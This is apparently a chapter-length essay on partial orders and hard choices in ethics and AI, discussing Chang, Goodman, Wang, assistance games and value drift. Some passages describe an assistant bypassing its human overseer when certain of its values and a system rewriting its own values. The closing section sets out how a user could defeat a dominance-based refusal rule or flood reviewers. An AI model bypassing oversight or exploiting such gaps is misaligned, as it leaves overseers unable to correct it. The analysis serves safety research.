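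Abolition is a case where waiting would have been a mistake. Sen imagines that Adam Smith would have wanted a larger role for markets after slavery than Mary Wollstonecraft would. They could agree that slavery had to end without settling that difference, and waiting to settle it would have kept people enslaved for longer.

Ruth Chang proposes that we commit ourselves to one of the options. She distinguishes the reasons a situation gives us from the reasons we create through our own will. When two careers are on a par, the given reasons aren't enough to choose between them, but someone can commit herself to a life in music and thereby create a reason to pursue it. Picking at random, by contrast, gives her no more reason to be a musician tomorrow than she had yesterday. Commitment also fills the gap in the defence against the money pump, because someone who has committed herself to B has a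 reason to refuse A that doesn't depend on what she once gave up.

Chang limits this power to create reasons to cases in which the reasons we are given have run out. People therefore can't justify a terrible cause by committing themselves to it, just as a government can't justify staying in N by committing itself to N. Commitment also doesn't make the chosen option better. If a country commits itself to the greater solidarity of Y, it has a reason to build its schools and hospitals accordingly, but X and Y remain unranked in the moral order, and a neighbouring country that commits itself to X has made no mistake.

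Commitment suits individuals best, because the person who commits also lives with most of the results. When a government commits a country to Y, many of the people who lose freedom never agreed to it, and some haven't been born yet. Chang's proposal is more plausible for a society if those who bear the losses have a real say in the decision and their successors can reconsider it. The government that wants the oil under its rain forest can't create a reason to move the people who live there just by committing to growth, since the way of life that would disappear is theirs.

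## What a partial order can and cannot tell an AI system

A government with two unranked reforms can deliberate, draw lots or commit to one. An AI system that acts for people may face unranked options thousands of times a day. Its developers, or the system itself, may also have to decide whether to change its values. A partial order can help with both kinds of decision, but ranking options and ranking values require separate orders.

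### Ranking actions and ranking values

An AI system needs an order of actions to choose what to do, and an order of value systems to judge a change in its values. Each value system is itself a way of ranking actions, but knowing that one value system is better than another doesn't settle what to do in a given case.

Suppose an assistant ranks reforms by freedom alone. It recommends reform X, which scores 7 on freedom and 5 on solidarity, over reform Y, which scores 5 and 8. Its developers then add solidarity to its values, so that it recommends a reform only if that reform dominates the alternative, meaning it scores at least as high on both values and higher on at least one. The assistant can no longer rank X and Y, because each scores higher on one value. If solidarity matters, the assistant now has better values but gives less guidance.

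A better value system can still be wrong in some cases where a worse one is right. Suppose two value systems, U and V, disagree about ten equally important cases, and V is right about eight of them. V is better overall, but U is right about the other two. If we can't tell which two, it is sensible to follow V every time and accept that it will sometimes be wrong.

The moral graph, which ranks values by wisdom, has the same limit. Someone who learns that curiosity is a wiser value than discipline still doesn't know how to act in a particular situation, such as deciding what to do about tonight's homework.

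### Does AI need a single number?

Most discussion of AI and incomplete orders is about actions. Goodman argues that AI faces choices it "cannot, and should not, resolve". Developers train a machine-learning system with an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about a result to one number. Any two numbers are equal, or one is larger. If two options are on a par, neither is better and they aren't equal, so no objective function can represent how they compare.

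Goodman directs this argument at the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who proposes that machines learn what we value by observing our choices. If people partly create their reasons when they commit to an option, a machine can't learn all their values from their earlier behaviour.

Goodman's main example is a hiring algorithm that should treat men and women fairly. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness for such algorithms, and many of them conflict. One definition, equalized odds, requires the algorithm to select the same share of suitable men as of suitable women, and the same share of unsuitable men as of unsuitable women. Another, demographic parity, requires it to select the same share of all male applicants as of all female applicants.

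Suppose 60% of the women who apply and 30% of the men would do the job well. Equalized odds requires the algorithm to select the same share *t* of the good candidates and the same share *f* of the others in both groups. It therefore selects 0.6*t* + 0.4*f* of the women and 0.3*t* + 0.7*f* of the men. Demographic parity requires these two amounts to be equal, which happens only if *t* = *f*. The algorithm then selects good and unsuitable candidates at the same rate, which is no better than choosing at random.

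This proves that the two standards conflict, but not that they are on a par. A hospital might have good reason to care more about equalized odds when it hires surgeons. Goodman therefore also needs the claim that fairness is an essentially contested concept, meaning that no argument can settle its correct use.

The general argument also proves less than Goodman concludes. A system can store several objective functions and rank two options only when all the functions agree, which is how a set of utility functions represents incomplete preferences. The argument therefore applies only to systems with a single objective. Whether AI should resolve hard choices is a separate question about who has the right to decide. For example, we might want a jury to decide a case even if a machine would reach the correct verdict more often.

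### Machines that flag hard choices

Ruth Chang wants to redesign AI systems so that they recognise hard choices. In *Human in the Loop!*, she accepts that machines already make choices for us, such as which news we read and who gets a mortgage, and doubts that any government could stop this. People already take part in some of these decisions, as when a soldier has to activate an autonomous weapon or a programmer sets the weights in a formula. Chang proposes that people also step in when the options are on a par.

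*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes how this might work in recruitment. When two candidates are on a par, the system flags the choice instead of ranking them. The hiring committee then decides which values matter most for the post, and its answer affects both the outcome and the algorithm's later behaviour. Chang's team is also building an app for personal choices that sets out the values at stake and asks users what they are willing to commit to. The project lasts one year and uses simplified "toy" models, so even a good result would be weak evidence of how the design would perform in a court or a hospital.

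Chang doesn't think a machine could take over the committee's role by predicting what it would say. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports Chang's view that machines can predict our commitments but can't make them for us. Suppose an app correctly predicts that a student will choose philosophy over law. On Chang's view, the student's own commitment makes philosophy the better choice for her. If she enrols only because the app told her to, she has drifted into philosophy and the two careers are still on a par.

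The interviewer in Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* asks why it matters if a machine chooses between two options when neither is worse, since it hasn't made a bad decision and could still get all the easy cases right. Chang compares this to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, city and spouse. Even if none of these choices is bad, the child becomes the person the parents wanted. The comparison is convincing for choices that shape a life, and it extends to politics, where citizens have a claim to govern themselves. It gives much less reason to interrupt a delivery robot choosing between two streets.

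Building the Parity Model on a partial order raises a further difficulty. Chang thinks we may always toss a coin between incomparable options, but between options on a par only if we have an outside reason, such as saving time. Since a preorder doesn't distinguish the two cases, a system that finds a gap can't tell from the order whether to call the committee or toss a coin. It would be more practical to refer a gap to people when the stakes are high, whatever explains the gap.

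### Can a machine find the gaps?

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, agrees with Chang and Goodman that current AI systems can't deal with hard choices, but thinks Chang and Goodman don't explain why. Wang calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equal, even for someone who knows all the facts. This definition covers both parity and incomparability. Wang argues that AI systems can't identify such options, and couldn't resolve the choice between them if they did.

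The identification problem comes from the way designers handle several objectives. They can combine the objectives into a weighted total, which ranks every pair of options, or use a Pareto method, which discards the dominated options and returns the rest. Wang argues that the options it returns may be equally good, incommensurable or clearly ranked.

Wang's example is a choice between 3 apples with 4 oranges and 1 apple with 7 oranges. Suppose three people make this choice, each with a different view of how much weight apples deserve.

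| Person | Weight on apples | Value of 3 apples and 4 oranges | Value of 1 apple and 7 oranges | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 | Indifferent |
| Ben | 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.2 | Prefers the first |
| Cleo | Anything from 0.5 to 0.7 | 3.5 to 3.3 | 4.0 to 2.8 | Can't rank them |

Neither bundle dominates the other, so a Pareto method returns both bundles to all three people. It would even return both options in a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, because the cake does better on one objective.

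Pareto methods are still useful for ruling options out. Wang describes a study in which Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for sharing donated livers across the United States. Sharing livers more widely makes access fairer between regions but lengthens the organs' journeys. The researchers identified the dominated policies and left the choice among the others to policymakers. Wang doesn't object to this, but points out that no later step in the software could have identified which of the remaining policies were equally good.

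Measuring a model's uncertainty doesn't reveal whether two options are incomparable. If a model gives each option a 50% chance of being better, it may lack information, the options may be tied, or they may be incomparable.

Large language models are a harder case for Wang, because they can say that a choice is hard and explain why. Wang replies that a model asked to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona is only playing the role of someone making that choice, since it has no holiday to plan. This reply is weaker for models that act. Benavoli and colleagues mention customer-service agents that decide whether to grant refunds, and those decisions affect real customers even if the agent is only playing a role. It matters whether such a system reports a hard choice when the values it serves leave a gap in the ranking of its options. Wang thinks behaviour alone can't show this, but the small-improvement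 test would at least let us rule out a tie.

Wang gives three reasons to care. If no single set of weights is correct, a system that needs one can't be fully aligned with our values. People may also distrust an adviser who never finds a choice hard, as we would distrust someone who found it easy to choose between caring for his mother and fighting the Nazis. Choices are also unreliable training data, because the record of a trip to Lisbon doesn't show whether the traveller preferred Lisbon from the start, picked it arbitrarily or came to prefer it after long thought.

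### A panel of reward models

Wang suggests giving an AI system several reward models, each with its own permissible set of weights. The system prefers an option if every model scores it higher, and is indifferent if every model scores the options equally. If the models rank the options differently, the choice is hard.

This method implements the intersection order in software. For Cleo, two models are enough, one that gives apples a weight of 0.5 and one that gives them 0.7. They rank the two bundles differently, and still do if we add a fifth of an orange to the first, so the system passes the small-improvement test. Wang doesn't test whether the method would work in practice and expects it to be slower and more expensive than using one model.

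The panel can find only the gaps that its weights imply. If Cleo's developers had chosen weights from 0.45 to 0.55, every model would have ranked the second bundle higher and the system would have flagged nothing. So people have to decide which trade-offs are reasonable before the system can find a hard choice. Reward models that learn from data may also disagree because some of them learned badly. Wang distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from incommensurability, but we can't tell which one is present just from seeing two trained models disagree.

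### Can a machine close them?

The resolution problem would remain. For Wang, resolving a hard choice means coming to prefer one option through deliberation, as people do when they reconsider what they want from life. Tossing a coin selects an option but leaves the choice just as hard. Some AI systems can already modify their own reward models to a limited extent, but they use procedures that people designed for human purposes. Wang concludes that no known technology lets a machine revise its objectives the way people revise theirs.

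Wang is not sure that we should want a system that can change its own objectives. It might change them in ways we would reject, and its decisions would be harder to explain. We may also think that some trade-offs belong to people even if a machine could make them. But there may be cases where there is no time to consult a person and a random choice seems inappropriate. Wang adds that if we ever hold machines accountable for their choices, we may also want them to do more than choose at random.

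The resolution problem seems less serious than the identification problem for a system that acts on an order of moral states. Coming to prefer X to Y, like committing to X, wouldn't make X the better reform. The system should avoid the options we can rank as worse, and someone with the authority to choose among the others should have done so or agreed to leave the choice to chance.

### An assistant that asks

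A machine needs a reason to refer choices to people. Researchers study this with the assistance game, in which an assistant tries to serve a person's values but has to learn what they are. It can act, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then allows or stops the action.

Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to grant a refund. It estimates a 60% chance that the refund gains the company 4 points and a 40% chance that it loses the company 5. Granting the refund without asking anyone is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4 points on average. The assistant could also ask a manager who judges refunds correctly nine times out of ten.

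| The assistant's belief | Acts alone | Does nothing | Asks the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of gaining 4, 40% chance of losing 5 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.96 |
| Certain to gain 4 | 4 | 0 | 3.6 |

The uncertain assistant does best by asking, because the manager will usually stop a bad refund, while the certain one does best by acting alone, because it expects the manager only to add mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues prove more generally that if people make mistakes, an assistant will accept their supervision only if it is uncertain about their values. In 1,000 simulations, an assistant that kept only its single best estimate of the person's values never deferred.

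A rational manager with incomplete preferences looks error-prone to the assistant when she is forced to choose between incomparable options. If the assistant is also certain about her values, it will bypass her.

Benavoli and colleagues solve this by letting her say that options are incomparable and giving the assistant a separate payoff for each of her values. They prove that if she is rational, deferring to her is never dominated by acting alone or doing nothing. They expect the assistant to defer more often than before, since several values are harder to learn than one.

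Asking is never dominated, but that doesn't make it the best option. Acting alone may be undominated too, and then the order permits the assistant to ask but doesn't require it. In the model, an undecided assistant takes no action, and the person also keeps things as they are unless the action is better. So the assistant's caution comes partly from a default that favours inaction, which is reasonable for refunds but poor for dispatching ambulances.

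Some comparisons are too important to leave open. Benavoli and colleagues propose that obeying an instruction to shut down should take absolute priority over the assistant's task. The order then ranks shutting down above staying on, however much the assistant could achieve by continuing.

### When the person is a whole society

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022), an earlier proposal for systems that affect many people, distinguishes an AI system that serves its operator from one that serves society. A recommendation algorithm that keeps users engaged but makes politics more polarised may do what its operator wants and still harm society.

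Korinek and Balwit don't expect society to have a complete ranking, because people disagree, so they use a partial ordering made up of the comparisons on which people generally agree. A system is socially aligned if its choices fit that ordering and misaligned if they contradict it. Where society disagrees, the ordering doesn't determine what the system should do. Sometimes people agree that the operator should be free to choose, as when a company designs a new product. In other cases any choice will be contentious, and Korinek and Balwit think one task of governance is to settle such conflicts.

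They expect larger groups to agree on less, so an ordering for all of humanity will have more gaps than one for a small town. To reduce the gaps, they suggest accepting near-universal agreement instead of unanimity. This helps, but it can break transitivity. Suppose twenty equal-sized groups rank twenty options in the same circular order, each starting at a different option. Then 95% of people prefer the first option to the second, 95% prefer the second to the third, and so on, and 95% prefer the twentieth to the first. With fewer than twenty options, agreement of at least 95% can't produce a cycle. Anyone who relaxes unanimity should therefore check for cycles before giving the result to a machine.

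### When it pays to clarify values

The other use of a partial order is to judge changes in values. London and Mohseni's proof that it is worth clarifying values before choosing applies to AI systems as well as people. An agent that picks the better of two ways to carry out an option can expect to do better than the average of the two.

The proof depends on three assumptions. The agent must think the two ways might differ in value. It must lose nothing by looking closer. And it must not expect its valuation of the option to go up or down on average. London and Mohseni call this third assumption the refinement reflection principle.

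They also show that if each round of clarification carries a penalty and brings a smaller expected gain than the last, the agent should continue until the next round's expected gain would be less than its penalty. Suppose three rounds have expected gains of 2, 1 and 0.5 points, and each carries a penalty of 0.6. The agent should stop after two rounds, with an expected net gain of 1.8 points.

Clarification can make two options comparable without anyone choosing weights. Suppose an assistant can't rank reform X (7 points of freedom and 5 of solidarity) against Y (5 and 8). It then finds two ways to carry out Y, one scoring 8 and 9 and the other 2 and 7. Their average is still 5 and 8, but the first scores higher than X on both values. London and Mohseni prove only that this has a positive probability of happening, unless the agent is sure in advance that it won't.

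If a system rewrote its values so that every option scored 100 points, the change would be a huge gain by its new values. The theorem gives the system no reason to do this, because it could predict that its valuations would rise, which violates the reflection principle. London and Mohseni say their result concerns commitments the agent already has. The result supports an assistant that asks what respect for privacy requires in a new situation, but not one that replaces privacy with another value. It also doesn't rank value systems, so we can't use it to decide whether a proposed replacement would be an improvement.

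### How values can drift downwards

Suppose we have a partial order of value systems and must decide which changes to an AI system's values to allow. The strictest rule is to allow a change only if the new values rank above the old ones. Because the order is transitive, the system's values then can't end up ranked below the ones it started with, however many changes it makes.

A more permissive rule gives no such protection, because it also accepts changes between unranked versions, where neither is worse than the other. Suppose an assistant should take account of its users, bystanders, animals and future people. We can compare versions of the assistant by their mistakes, as with the moral codes earlier, counting each ignored group as a mistake.

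| Version | Groups it ignores | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Animals | – | – |
| 2 | Bystanders | Unranked | Unranked |
| 3 | Animals and future people | Unranked | Worse |
| 4 | Bystanders and users | Unranked | Unranked |
| 5 | Animals, future people and users | Unranked | Worse |

Each change corrects at least one mistake and adds at least one new one, so the permissive rule allows all four changes. But the assistant ignored one group at the start and ignores three by the end. The money pump works the same way, but this sequence doesn't require anyone to exploit the system. Developers could produce it by accident if they correct whatever users complained about most recently.

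We can prevent some of this by keeping every earlier version and rejecting any new version that ranks below one of them. Version 3 would then be rejected because it is worse than version 1. But the assistant could still move from version 2 to a version that ignores both future people and users. That version doesn't rank below version 1 or version 2, even though it ignores two groups and each of them ignored only one. If we think the number of mistakes matters, we have to add that to the order.

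The strict rule also has a drawback, because it rejects any correction that introduces even a small new mistake. An assistant might have to keep ignoring animals because every available fix makes it slightly less attentive to bystanders. For an ordinary update that developers can test and reverse, a permissive rule seems reasonable if they keep a record of earlier versions. The strict rule makes more sense when a system changes its own values and nobody checks each step.

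### Who holds the standard fixed?

The strict rule works only if every comparison uses the same order. A system that judges each change by its current values uses a different order every time. Version 2 may be an improvement by version 1's values, version 3 by version 2's, and a return to version 1 by version 3's. The system then goes in a circle, even though no version is inconsistent. To keep the guarantee, someone other than the system has to hold the standard fixed.

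In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that fixed standards are themselves dangerous in a capable, autonomous system because the system changes the world people wrote them for. Suppose developers train an assistant to get people's consent before it does anything important, and they define consent as explicit approval. As people come to trust the assistant, they approve things they would once have refused, and it becomes less clear that they consent freely. A partial order that measures consent only by approval would record no loss.

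This is a good reason to revise the standards, and a partial order lets us do so without starting again. If we divide consent into approval and freedom from manipulation, a change that looked like an improvement may become unranked. Under dominance, though, adding a standard can't reverse a strict ranking. We would need to recheck the changes we had already accepted, and the newly unranked ones would be those whose verdicts had depended on the old definition.

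AI companies that publish rules for their models also expect to revise them. Anthropic says in *Claude's new constitution* that it wants its model Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", including when Claude is uncertain about morality. In *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an 'Ongoing Inquiry'*, rickmossart quotes the constitution's statement that "our collective moral knowledge is still evolving". Anthropic concedes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that Claude's behaviour may not always reflect the document's ideals. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* that final authority lies with Anthropic's "legitimate decision-making processes", and that operators and users rank below the company.

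OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company promises to keep revising the principles and to invite public feedback.

These statements treat moral views as open to improvement, and Anthropic's arrangement puts a standard outside the model. But neither a ranking of who has authority nor a promise to revise specifies which values are better or which revisions would be improvements. With each new version, both companies could publish the cases it handles better and worse than the last one. Readers could then see whether a revision dominated the old version or fixed some faults while introducing others.

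### When the order gives no answer

Spizzirri also objects to using incomplete orders to choose actions, arguing that they "defer commensuration; they do not eliminate it". A moderation system balancing free expression against users' safety can leave some pairs of decisions unranked, but it must still either remove a post or leave it up. Spizzirri sees three ways for it to choose. It can apply hidden weights, which brings back the single ranking the incomplete order was meant to avoid. It can choose arbitrarily, which Spizzirri thinks abandons the claim to be aligned with our values. Or it can ask a person every time, which is impossible at scale.

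A partial order does not settle every choice, but it lets an AI system reject every option that ranks below another available one. If our values really favour none of the remaining options over the others, an arbitrary choice among them is consistent with those values. The system needs to ask people only about choices between options that the order does not rank.

The order is therefore most useful as a veto. Korinek and Balwit's definition of social misalignment works this way, because a choice counts as misaligned only if it contradicts a comparison on which people agree. A veto requires much less agreement than a complete set of instructions. People who disagree about the limits of free expression can still agree to forbid a decision that makes users less safe and protects no one's speech.

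Referring incomparable cases to people is harder. Suppose a system moderates 10,000 posts a day and its order settles 94% of them. Reviewing the other 600 at two minutes each takes 20 hours of work a day, and reviewers are unlikely to deliberate much in that time. If the order relied on dominance over five unrelated standards, it would settle only one pair in sixteen, and the system would refer more than 9,000 posts. Some decisions can't wait even two minutes. Wang points out that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would defeat its purpose and cause accidents.

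People can avoid much of this work by choosing policies in advance, as with the donated livers. Once policymakers have chosen one of the undominated policies, a computer can rank the patients for every liver without consulting anyone. The Parity Model allows something similar, because a committee's answer also affects later cases. A car maker could decide in advance, with public consultation, how its cars should divide risk between passengers and cyclists. Developers should store such decisions separately from the moral order, so that a later committee can see which rankings came from moral agreement and which someone chose.

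People can also exploit gaps in the order. Suppose a system refuses any response that another response dominates. A safe response scores 6 on safety, honesty and convenience, while a harmful one scores 2, 2 and 6, so the system refuses the harmful one. A user can then rewrite the request so that the harmful response scores 7 on convenience. Now neither response dominates the other, and the rule no longer excludes the harmful one. Someone could also send thousands of such requests to overwhelm the reviewers.

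Limiting the weights would prevent this particular result. If convenience has weight *c* and the other two standards share the rest, the harmful response scores 2 + 5*c* and the safe one scores 6, so the harmful one scores higher only if *c* is above 0.8. Hardly anyone would give convenience that much weight. Developers who exclude such weights restore the veto without having to agree on how safety compares with honesty.
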